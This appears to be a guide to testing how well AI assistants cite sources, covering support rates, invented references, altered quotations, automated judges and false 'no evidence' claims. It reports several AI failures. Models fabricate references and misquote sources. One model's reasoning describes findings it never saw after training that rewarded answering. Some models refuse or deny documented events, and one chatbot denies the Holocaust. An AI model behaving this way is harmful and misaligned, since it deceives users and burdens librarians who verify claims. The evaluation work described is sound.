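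ALCE's rule for precision goes wrong when partial sources overlap. Suppose claim 5 had a third citation that, like the first, covers only the twelve positive studies. The tester could remove either one and the remaining sources would still support the claim, so the rule marks both as irrelevant even though the claim needs one of them. Liu and colleagues avoid this by accepting every partly supporting citation as long as the citations together support the claim fully and none does so alone.

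Testers must also choose how to combine results across answers. If one answer has only one citation, which is good, and another has 20, of which 10 are good, averaging the two precision scores counts each answer equally and gives 75%. Pooling the citations counts each citation equally and gives 11 / 21, or 52%.

High scores on all of these measures don't guarantee a useful answer. Gao and colleagues found that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by copying the first two sentences of the top search result and citing it, but the copied text covered little of the correct answer. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem in Bing Chat, which had the highest citation precision of the four products they tested and the lowest ratings for usefulness. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution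 from its sources.

An answer can also be right while its citations are poor. On one of ALCE's question sets, ChatGPT answered from memory and a program then attached the closest-matching passage to each sentence. These answers were nearly as correct as those ChatGPT wrote from retrieved passages (38% against 40%), but their citation recall was 27%, compared with 74%. Attaching only one passage to each sentence may be why this method did so much worse than the later citing methods that Saxena and colleagues tested.

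### Published results

The best-known figure dates from February and March 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest. Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, and 34 crowd workers graded the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. YouChat lowered the first average substantially, because citations fully supported only 11% of its sentences, compared with an average of 65% for the other three. Grading took about four minutes per answer with citations, so 3,000 answers would take 200 hours, which explains why later studies use software.

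Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven models on 800 medical questions and checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported. The percentages for responses are higher partly because a response with even one unsupported statement is not fully supported. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of being unsupported, 83% of responses with five statements would contain at least one unsupported statement.

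Onweller and colleagues at the consultancy PwC tested 14 models as deep research agents. A program extracted the citations, and a model judge decided whether each cited page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic. But the share of citations judged to support the facts ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A working link to a relevant page is therefore rather weak evidence that the page supports the sentence.

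The researchers also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. The table shows the share of citations that passed the fact check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall of about 42% given in the abstract is in percentage points (62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6). Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload. The pairing rule could also contribute if longer reports have more uncited sentences before each citation.

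The samples appear to be small. The paper gives a total of 130 questions, but each model probably answered only 30, because the shares of questions on which models produced a cited report (83.3%, 96.7% and 16.7%, for example) all match whole numbers out of 30. In the test of search depth, the percentages for Claude Opus 4.6 at ten calls could come from as few as 39 citations, which would give a margin of error of about 14 points. The fall for GPT-5.4 is too large to dismiss as sampling error, but the fall for Claude Opus 4.6 is less certain.

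*Verified Misguidance* is far larger. Seo and colleagues took 400 questions from each of 28 question-and-answer communities on Stack Exchange, covering subjects such as medicine, law and programming. They put all 11,200 questions to ten models from five providers within 15 days. After removing pages they couldn't download or grade, they had 761,495 pairs of a sentence and its cited source. A model judge scored each pair from 1 to 5 for fidelity to the source, and scores of 1 or 2 counted as failures. Overall, 30.6% of citations failed, ranging from 12.3% for Claude Haiku to 44.9% for the worst model. Most sources either fully supported the sentence or didn't support it at all.

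The researchers also scored whether each type of source suited the subject, since a personal blog may be fine for cooking but not for medicine. By this measure, 27.1% of citations were unsuitable. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations were unsuitable, but 42.3% failed on fidelity. Claude Haiku did much better on fidelity, but 30.1% of its citations were unsuitable. Testing only fidelity would therefore rank the two models in the opposite order from testing only suitability.

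Claude Sonnet's citations failed on fidelity only 13.1% of the time, but it gave 12.7 citations per response on average, and 62.9% of its responses contained at least one failure. Counting unsuitable sources and sources written for the wrong purpose as well, between 71% and 96% of responses had a flawed citation, depending on the model. (Elsewhere the paper gives the maximum as 90%.)

Seo and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the pages they couldn't download were mostly forums and blogs. This is a good reason to treat the suitability rate as a lower bound, but not the fidelity rate, because it doesn't show that assistants misreport forums more often than other pages.

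The rates in these studies depend heavily on method. In *Verified Misguidance*, Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet are less than one point apart on fidelity. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 17 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the fact check. The versions and tasks may differ, but such a large change in the gap suggests that failure rates shouldn't be compared directly across studies. The finding that working links often fail to support the text looks solid, because all three later studies found it with different questions and judges.

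### Fabricated references

Some citations fail the first check because the cited document does not exist. Seo and colleagues use "fabricated" for a different fault, claims that are missing from a real source. Testers should distinguish the two because they have different remedies. According to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, either fault can make an answer look more legitimate than it is.

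*Trust, truth and transparency* explains that a model writing a reference from memory favours plausible wording over accuracy. References are easy to imitate because their form is so regular. Asked about birdsong in offices, a model might combine a real researcher who studies noise at work, a real journal that covers the subject, and a title much like those of real papers. A reader who recognises the author or the journal is more likely to trust the whole reference.

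An invented reference can also imply something false. In one example from the toolkit, ChatGPT linked to a nonexistent Wikipedia article called "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". The EU has no official policy of that name either.

A dead link does not prove that a reference is fabricated. Seo and colleagues describe a model that cited the Fifth National Climate Assessment, a real US government report, at an address that had gone offline months earlier. To tell the two cases apart, testers can work through these checks:

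1. Look up any identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code for a publication), and see whether it leads to the document named in the reference.
2. Search for the exact title in a library catalogue and a subject index, and search a web archive for the address.
3. If the reference names a journal, volume and pages, open that issue's table of contents. If another article occupies those pages, the reference is wrong as written.
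4. Check the author's list of publications for a similar title, in case the document is real and the details are wrong.

The tester should record each cited source as found, found with wrong details, not found, or shown not to exist. The tester should find the document itself, not just a mention of it, because an invented reference can end up in the bibliography of a published article or on a web page, where it will turn up in later searches and look real.

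With search, a system can copy addresses from its results instead of inventing them, but it is difficult to say exactly how much this reduces fabrication. Onweller and colleagues found one failed link among 2,159 checks of GPT-5.4, and the two Gemini models had the highest failure rates of the large providers' models, at 5% to 6%. In *Verified Misguidance*, the share of citations to unreachable sources ranged from 2.1% to 15.5%, and Google's models were again among the worst, at over 14%. These figures include real pages that had moved or closed, so the rate of invented addresses is probably lower.

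Figures for models without search are older or harder to interpret. In the prostate cancer study, which tested a version of ChatGPT with data up to 2021, 2 of 30 references (7%) were untraceable despite extensive searches on Google and in libraries. With so few references, the true rate could be from about 1% to 22%. Onweller and colleagues quote a range of 11% to 57% for invented citations across commercial models, taken from a benchmark of scientific references called CiteAudit. This is much higher than their own rates of failed links, but the tasks are different, and they do not specify whether the models in CiteAudit could search. A fair test would be to ask the same model for references on the same questions with and without search, and put both sets through the four checks above.

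Much of the work created by invented references falls on people who had no part in the conversation. A librarian can usually confirm a real reference quickly, because the search ends when the document turns up. With an invented one, every search fails, and the librarian has to decide when to stop. Suppose a reader brings in 20 references, two of them invented. If each real one takes two minutes to find and each invented one takes half an hour to rule out, the two invented ones take 60 of the 96 minutes. Archivists have a harder job because many of their documents are unique and some may not appear in any online catalogue. An archivist who can't find a plausible-looking file number may have to search the shelves, and a reader who trusts the assistant may suspect that the archive is withholding the file.

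*When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that users have to verify references themselves after the assistant has already given them a convenient answer, and that they may lack the time or database access to do so.

### Altered quotations

Quotations need a stricter check than other claims. According to the toolkit, a full or partial quotation should match the cited source word for word. A paraphrase can change every word and still be faithful, but readers expect words in quotation marks to be the speaker's own.

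One of the toolkit's examples shows that changing a single word can matter. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE asked ChatGPT what the French politician Marine Le Pen had done. The answer mentioned Jordan Bardella, her successor as party leader, as a possible presidential candidate and said he lacked "experience". According to RTVE's evaluator, the source suggested that he lacked "preparation", which the evaluator called "a very relevant nuance". A lack of preparation sounds more like a personal failing than a lack of experience, which a young politician can't do much about. The toolkit lists this example under fidelity to sources, not altered quotes, so ChatGPT may have been paraphrasing. If the answer had put "experience" in quotation marks as the source's own word, it would also have been an altered quotation.

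To check a quotation, the tester first searches the source for the exact words, ignoring differences in punctuation and line breaks. If the search finds no match, the tester looks for the closest passage and compares the two word by word. Software that reports only how similar they are can miss serious changes. Suppose a study contains the sentence "We found no clear reduction in sick leave in offices with birdsong," and the assistant quotes it as "We found a clear reduction in sick leave in offices with birdsong." Eleven of the twelve words are the same, so a program that accepts any match above 90% would pass the quotation even though it reverses the finding.

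Translated quotations can't match the source word for word, so someone who reads both languages should compare the meaning. The tester should also record whether the assistant told the user that the quotation was translated.

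## Checking the automated judges

Grading by hand is too slow for large tests, so testers use software to judge whether sources support claims. The software makes mistakes, and testers need to know how many before they can rely on its results.

### Entailment models and model judges

An entailment model is a fairly small language model trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled by whether the first text implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Given a source passage and a claim, the model scores how likely the passage is to imply the claim. The tester picks a cut-off and counts claims that score below it as unsupported. These models need little computing power and give the same score every time, but many can process only a few hundred words at once.

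A model judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the claim, the passage and a written rubric. The rubric might set out the four grades of support described earlier, with an example of each. Testers can change the rubric without training a new model. But a model judge costs much more to run, and it may grade the same claim and passage differently on another day.

Some testers use simpler scores of how similar two texts are, but these can miss a single word that reverses a finding, as they can with altered quotations.

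### A good score on one dataset may not carry over

*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tested eight automatic scorers on 1,610 items from four datasets. People had already labelled whether the cited evidence supported each item. Each scorer's result is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random supported item above a random unsupported one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows three of the eight scorers: a standard entailment model, BERTScore (a similarity score) and MiniCheck (a model built for checking claims against documents). The last row gives results for a separate set of 2,150 items.

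| Dataset | Entailment model | BERTScore | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| ExpertQA | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| HAGRID (long answers, short evidence) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight on AttributedQA but scored close to chance on LFQA. The failure is partly specific to this model, since another entailment model, trained on different data, scored 0.72 on LFQA. Long answers don't explain it, because the same model was the best on HAGRID, where answers are also long. The length of LFQA's passages, about 320 words, might contribute, although doubling the amount of text the model could read made no difference.

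Picking the scorer with the best average on three datasets and using it on the fourth gave an AUROC 0.17 lower, on average, than using the best scorer for each dataset. Using MiniCheck on every dataset would have narrowed that gap to 0.04, but a tester would have needed the results from all four to know that.

Ding and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 4.8 as a model judge. Its scores on the four datasets ranged from 0.73 to 0.92, with no sharp drop on LFQA. It cost about 100 times as much as the automatic scorers and gave no usable score for 15% of the items.

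Adding a second model judge does not replace human grading. On 160 items, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.83 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect), but their agreement with the human labels was only about 0.47. Some of that gap may come from mistakes in the human labels, especially on ExpertQA, where every automatic scorer did badly. But two models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that their grades are right.

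### Tools that look for false references

Checking whether a reference exists is a separate task with its own software. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests such tools on 2,526 bibliography entries. The genuine entries are mostly papers from large machine-learning conferences. The false ones contain 14 types of error, from an invented identifier to a real title with one or two words changed. The researchers tested twelve language models that judged each entry from memory, and a program that looks up DOIs. They also gave some models access to databases.

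A tool can miss false references or flag genuine ones. The last two columns below show how many of a tool's flags would be right, based on the published rates, if 2% or 20% of references are false. Kim and colleagues consider 2% realistic for conference papers.

| Tool | False references caught | Genuine references flagged | Flags that are right, if 2% are false | Flags that are right, if 20% are false |
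|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 22% | 4% | 9% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 11% | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 4% | 34% |
| GPT-5.1 with databases | 97% | 48% | 4% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 3% | 24% |

Suppose a tester uses Claude Opus 4.7 to check 1,000 references, of which 20 are false. It catches 18 of them but also flags about 151 genuine ones, so a librarian has to check about 169 references to find the 18 false ones. Claude would be more useful for checking an assistant that invents a fifth of its references, but 40% of the flags would still be wrong.

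Database access made the false alarms worse. GPT-5.1 tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match, although each database has gaps. A better rule is to flag a reference only if none of the databases has it or a record contradicts it, and to send other doubtful cases to a person.

Most of the models also flagged genuine papers that were newer than their training data. On papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false alarm rate rose from 41% to 76%, and eight of the models flagged between 60% and 89% of genuine entries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had later cutoffs, stayed at 12% and 7%. They may handle unfamiliar papers better, or they may have seen these papers in training, and the test can't fully separate the two explanations. An assistant that cites the latest research could score worse than one that cites old papers solely because of the judge's false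 alarms.

The best results in *HALLMARK* came from Kim and colleagues' own program, bibtex-updater, combined with a language model that handled entries the program couldn't classify with confidence. The combination caught 99% of false references and flagged 4% of genuine ones. They treat this as an upper limit because they developed the program alongside the test. If a real paper cited with the wrong venue or authors doesn't count as false, bibtex-updater does better without the language model.

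A judge's error rate can change even when the model's name stays the same. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7% of genuine entries in May 2026 and 15% of the same entries in September. Rewording the instructions changed some models' false-alarm rates by 10 to 37 percentage points. Testers should therefore measure a judge's errors with the exact instructions they will use, at about the time they use it.

### Correcting the judge's rate

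People measure a judge's errors by grading a random sample of claims from the test itself, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Sensitivity is the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of supported claims that it passes. People often check only the flagged claims, but then they can't tell how many unsupported claims the judge missed.

The claims that a judge flags are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

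observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model judges. (They count correct answers instead of errors, which swaps sensitivity and specificity.)

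If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 flags 20% of claims as unsupported, the true rate is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14%. At that rate, 143 of every 1,000 claims are unsupported. The judge flags 114 of those and 86 of the 857 supported claims, for a total of 200, or 20%.

This judge overstates low rates of unsupported claims and understates high ones. Its two kinds of error cancel out when a third of claims are unsupported. The judge in *Verified Misguidance* may have been better or worse, but if it had the same error rates, correcting for them would lower Claude Haiku's failure rate from 12.3% to about 3% and raise the worst model's from 44.9% to about 50%. The ranking would stay the same, but the worst model's failure rate would be 15 times Claude Haiku's instead of less than four times.

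The corrected rate is also less certain than the raw one. Suppose the judge graded 3,000 independent claims and people graded 200 of them. The people found 30 claims unsupported, and the judge had flagged 24 of those. They found the other 170 supported, and the judge had passed 153 of those. If the raw rate is 20%, its margin of error is only 1.4 points, a range that excludes the corrected rate of 14%. The corrected rate has a 95% interval from about 8% to 21%, and most of this uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity.

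Yet the human grades alone give a rate of 30 / 200 = 15%, with a narrower interval of about 10% to 20%, so the tester would have done better to ignore the judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes PPI++, a method that makes better use of both sets of grades. It starts from the human rate and adjusts it by part of the difference between the judge's rate on all the claims and its rate on the sample. In this example it gives about 15% with a margin of 4 points. According to Lee and colleagues, the older formula still works when the sample has a different share of errors from the test, whereas methods like PPI++ can then be biased.

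Most tests will need more than the 200 human grades that testers may see quoted as enough for an interval narrower than 10 points. That figure comes from an example by Lee and colleagues in which the corrected rate is exactly zero, so half of the interval falls below zero and they cut that half off.

### When the correction makes things worse

The formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is zero for a judge that guesses. When it is close to zero, a small error in sensitivity or specificity causes a large error in the result. The corrected rate can also be negative. If specificity is 0.90, the judge should flag at least 10% of claims through false alarms alone, so an observed rate of 8% gives a corrected rate of about −3%. Negative rates occurred in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of whether titles recommended by language models exist in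 a catalogue. For one catalogue, specificity was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

A judge's error rates on one assistant's answers may not hold for another's. Fiedler tested this with two small models answering biology exam questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Using one model's error rates for both can reverse a comparison, and in one case the interval clearly favoured the worse model. People should therefore grade a sample of answers from every assistant in the comparison, at least until they have shown that the judge's error rates are similar for all of them.

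### Sources that support a claim but didn't produce it

Even a perfect judge of whether a source supports a claim can't tell whether the model took the claim from that source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines two properties of citations in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers with the help of retrieved documents. A citation is correct if the source supports the statement. It is faithful if, in addition, the source was among the retrieved documents and had a causal effect on the statement. Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that supports this. The answer and the citation look the same whether the model took the fact from the page or learned it in training and then picked a page that matched.

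Wallat and colleagues tested for the second case by taking a short phrase that Command R+, a model trained to cite, had attributed to one document, adding it to the end of another document, and running the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the second document for it 57% of the time if that document was relevant but previously uncited, and 12% of the time if it was a random document.

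Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead. Planted words moved the citation in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions and 3% on web pages, so the 57% figure should not be taken as typical. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better.

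Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another possible explanation for these results. The planted words are in the second document, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the documents. They did not check by hand how often this happened.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run to the other to see which parts changed its tendency to cite. With the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the state at the word "Uganda" mattered a great deal. It appeared to carry a signal that the same name had occurred in the document, and swapping it was enough to restore or break the citation. The state at the answer itself was not among the most decisive parts. The model therefore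 seems to cite largely because names match.

This is good evidence about how one small model decides to cite in a simple setting, but it doesn't show that the model ignored the document when it wrote the answer, because van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers. The irrelevant documents also seem to have been about other subjects, in which case matching names was enough to distinguish them from the relevant ones. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would be a harder test.

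### Removing a source

A more direct test is to remove a source and see whether the answer changes. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) give a model ten documents, record its answer, and then run it ten more times, leaving out a different document each time. They score each change from 0 to 1, weighting the answer's wording at 80% and its citations at 20%. They then give each document one of four labels.

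| | Removing it changes the output a lot | Removing it changes the output less |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used | "Hallucinated citation" |
| Not cited | Influential but uncited | Low influence |

In their published example, the model was asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It answered correctly and cited the two right documents. According to the labels, however, it had used only one of them, and seven uncited documents had influenced its answer.

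This example is much weaker than it sounds. The average change across the ten documents was 0.97, so removing almost any of them changed nearly all of the output. Even the cited document with "weak" influence must have scored at least 0.65, since no document can score above 1. It was labelled weak because the cut-off depends on the question's median score. The measure also counts rewording as change, even if the answer is still yes. Faizan and Alharthi have no overall rate because they switched off the removal step in their main run of 7,405 questions, where it would have needed about eleven times as many model runs.

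Removing a document to see whether a claim changes is still a useful test, with two adjustments. The tester should check for changes in the claim itself, not its wording, and compare the effect with that of removing an irrelevant document. If two documents support the claim, its survival after one is removed is hard to interpret because the model still has the other, so the tester would have to remove both. If the claim remains after that, it probably came from training.

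### Does this matter to a reader?

Someone who wants to verify a single fact needs a source that supports it, and how the model found that source makes little difference. People also write things from memory and look up a reference afterwards. Khan and Bhuyan argue that an unfaithful citation defeats a careful reader's check, because the reader finds the right words in the source and is reassured. But in their example, the researchers had planted those words. Before that, the reader would have found an article that did support the answer.

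Faithfulness matters more when the evidence is mixed or changing. Suppose a model learned in training that birdsong reduces sick leave. It searches, finds all 20 studies, and cites one of the 12 that agree with what it learned in training. The citation would pass any check of whether the source supports the claim. But the 8 studies that found no effect had no influence on the answer, and neither would a new study that overturned the other 12. Improving the search would not help, because it already found the right studies.

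## Testing claims that no evidence or sources exist

An assistant may also tell a user that no evidence exists. To test such an answer, the tester has to find out independently whether any does and what the assistant did to look for it.

### Four statements that sound alike

Suppose a user asks whether sick leave fell at an invented insurance firm in Leeds after it started playing birdsong in its office. An assistant could give four negative answers.

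| Answer | What it describes | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| "I found no study of the Leeds office." | The assistant's own search | A log in which the assistant found one or never searched |
| "Nobody has published a study of the Leeds office." | All published work | One published study |
| "A study of the Leeds office found no fall in sick leave." | The result of a study | No such study, or a study with a different result |
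| "Sick leave did not fall in the Leeds office." | What happened there | The firm's attendance records |

If an assistant searches for studies on whether birdsong reduces sick leave and finds none, it can't conclude that none exist, because the search may have missed one. Nor can it conclude that birdsong doesn't work, because birdsong could reduce sick leave even if nobody has studied it. Studies that looked for an effect and found none would be actual evidence. "There is no evidence that birdsong reduces sick leave" could mean either that no studies exist or that studies found no effect. A manager might want to try birdsong if nobody has studied it, but drop the idea if good studies found no effect.

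*Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) draws a similar distinction for software that checks records. A record missing from the search results may still be in the archive. Even if it isn't there now, it may have arrived on time and been removed when its retention period ended.

Reading a few sources may not be enough to support a claim that no evidence exists. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes an automated research system that claimed earlier work had never separately tested a certain mathematical method. The checkers recovered the abstracts of four related papers but still labelled the claim unverifiable, because an abstract doesn't list every test in a paper.

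The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* describes three cases of these confusions, all involving Perplexity. In one, Perplexity was asked why people hate Tesla and claimed that the Portuguese broadcaster RTP had no information on the topic, although RTP had published relevant articles. In another, it was asked how many people an earthquake in Myanmar had killed. It said there was no coverage from the Norwegian broadcaster NRK and offered search results instead. Those results included NRK's own pages, so the search had worked and the error came afterwards.

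In the third case, the question was whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about it on 1tv.ge, a Georgian news site, and concluded that "according to 1tv.ge" he had not. It treated the lack of search results as evidence that the salute had not happened, then attributed that conclusion to an outlet that had not stated it.

### When a plain "no" is justified

Sometimes a missing item justifies a firm negative. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The assistant has a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. The answer is no if the list is the official index of the whole conference, but unknown if it contains only the top 20 search results or only papers from the main track.

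They built 2,500 pairs of such questions, with the same facts in both versions and only the completeness of the evidence changed, and measured two error rates:

over-closure = "no" answers on incomplete evidence / all questions with incomplete evidence

under-closure = "unknown" answers on complete evidence / all questions with complete evidence

Here, "complete" means complete for everything the question covers. The table shows the rates with a simple prompt and with a prompt that included the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

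| Model | Over-closure, simple prompt | Under-closure, simple prompt | Over-closure, rule and reasoning | Under-closure, rule and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 22% | 28% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 12% | 12% | 8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76% | 1% | 25% | 5% |

Min and colleagues conclude that prompting mostly moves errors from one kind to the other. This seems a little too negative about the prompt in the last two columns, which reduced both errors for two of the three models. Their conclusion fits other prompts better. For example, asking Qwen to check its own answer cut over-closure to 9% but raised under-closure to 42%.

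The models did worst when only the type of source indicated that a list was incomplete. In the four main prompting conditions, they recognised at most 28% of these incomplete lists. This is worrying because search results rarely come with a warning that they are incomplete. However, all three models are fairly small, and larger ones may do better.

### Possible causes

An assistant can wrongly claim that no evidence or sources exist for several reasons, and testers can seldom tell which from the answer alone. They need the log of searches, and sometimes a second run with one thing changed.

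*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) studied models that made claims without evidence when a single tool call would have settled the matter. In 64 cases where evidence was needed, an automatic rule added 21 missing calls. Ten of the unsupported claims were wrong, and the rule corrected all of them. The other 11 were right by luck. A Gemma 4 model called the tool in all 512 of its first responses. Skipping a search can therefore cause false claims, but how often this happens depends on the model, and these tasks were artificial.

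An assistant may wrongly claim that no sources exist because its search was too narrow. *VeriWeb* (2025) found that agents often made only a few tool calls, stopped early and searched with full sentences instead of keywords. Newer agents may search more persistently. A tester can check for this problem by searching for a source known to exist, first with the assistant's query and then with a better one.

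An assistant that is blocked from loading a page may treat the page as nonexistent. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends that software report which item is missing after a failed lookup and never treat the failure as a "no". It is hard to say how many false claims that a source doesn't exist come from blocked pages, but Seo and colleagues had many failed downloads, which suggests that the number could matter.

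A developer may block an assistant from discussing a topic, sometimes because a government requires it. Copilot refused to answer NRK's question about the Frosta case, in which a Norwegian doctor was accused of abusing patients, because the topic was "off-limits". The refusal kept the user from a legitimate news story but at least didn't imply that there was no story.

Other restrictions look more like missing evidence. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as one. The word "official" may make this literally true, but a reader could easily conclude that he isn't an activist.

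When asked questions in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the other five refused at most 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller for less sensitive topics, so a general lack of ability can't explain all of it. Pan and Xu acknowledge that this doesn't prove regulation caused the refusals. Some of the models date from 2023, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current products.

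*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a better design for testing whether a topic is restricted. It kept a political request the same and changed only the country. Chinese-developed models refused more often when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional place. A model that was cautious about politics in general would have refused equally often in each case. The design can't show whether the restriction came from the training data, later training or a filter.

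Models from outside China also have restrictions. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) analysed 156,486 descriptions of political figures by 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia. It found refusals or omissions in models from all three groups, most often about figures from the provider's own country. Overall, 3.3% of responses were refusals. The paper distinguishes error messages, stock refusals with identical wording, and refusals that the model composes itself. The last kind can sound like a lack of evidence, as in "I do not have access to actual data on people". *When chatbots become 'answer engines'* (Mehmeti, 2026) reports on a 2025 test of 100 questions about Kosovo, the Western Balkans and other disputes, in which Russia's Alice refused or evaded more often than ChatGPT or DeepSeek.

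A tester who suspects a restriction should swap the country or person in the question, repeat the original question in another language, and look for identical wording in answers to different questions.

Developers have good reasons to train models to be sceptical and reject false premises. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Because every story was false, this test can't show whether scepticism also leads chatbots to reject true stories.

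The toolkit describes one such rejection. When asked why two NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini called this "a misconception" and suggested that science fiction films might have confused the user. The astronauts had in fact spent over nine months on the space station after their spacecraft malfunctioned. It is unclear whether training to be sceptical caused this answer, since an old training cutoff or a skipped search could have the same effect.

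Training can also push a model the other way, and the evidence for this is more direct. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested Search-R1, a model trained with rewards for correct answers but not for answering "unknown". Even when its search tool reported finding nothing reliable, the model answered that it didn't know in under 1% of cases. In 72% of its wrong answers after such reports, its reasoning described a finding it had never seen.

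### Denials of documented events

Historical events are useful for testing false denial because the documents are plentiful and older than any model's training cutoff. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 11 writing tasks on each of 500 contested events that had both a mainstream account and a documented revisionist one. Depending on the model, between 10.6% and 31.6% of responses were no closer to the mainstream account than to the revisionist one. When the prompt asked for the revisionist version, the share rose to between 81% and 97%.

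The lower figures combine outright denials with responses that softened the facts, treated both accounts as equally valid, or admitted the core facts with some hedging. When asked for a museum label about a Soviet industrial accident in 1957, one model described a dam breach instead of the explosion of a nuclear waste tank. This is a serious error, but it looks more like invention than denial.

The measured rate also depends heavily on the judge model. For GPT-4.1-mini under neutral prompts, the three judge models gave rates of 8%, 17% and 28%. No professional historians helped compile the accounts, so these results are better for comparing models than for estimating how often any of them rewrites history.

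Outright denial occurs in products built for it. NEWSru.co.il, a Russian-language news site, reports that Euronews journalists asked a chatbot called Uncensored AI whether the Holocaust was real. It replied that the Holocaust was a lie and that nobody had found gas chambers at Auschwitz. The remains of gas chambers are still at the site. People often deny an event by claiming that there is no evidence for it, so testers should check that claim as they would any other factual claim.

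### A test with paired questions

As with collections of fact-checks, an assistant that always gives the same answer would score well on a one-sided set of questions. Testers therefore need both questions with known sources and questions without them, matched for subject, wording and difficulty.

For the first half, testers can take 100 questions with sources from the reference record. For the second, they write 100 similar questions and have an experienced searcher look for sources in several catalogues and languages. They keep a question only if this search finds nothing, though the search can't prove that no sources exist. *PhantomBench* (2026) has the same problem. It treats its invented concepts as non-existent if they don't appear in a large collection of web text, but some may exist anyway, especially since that collection ends in 2023.

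Testers can know for certain what an assistant could find if they limit its search to a closed collection. Chandradevan and colleagues ran each question on 21 million Wikipedia passages, then deleted every passage that could answer it and ran the question again. This method doesn't realistically test how an assistant searches the web.

Suppose two assistants take the test with 100 questions in each half, and that every answer either says "none" or offers a source.

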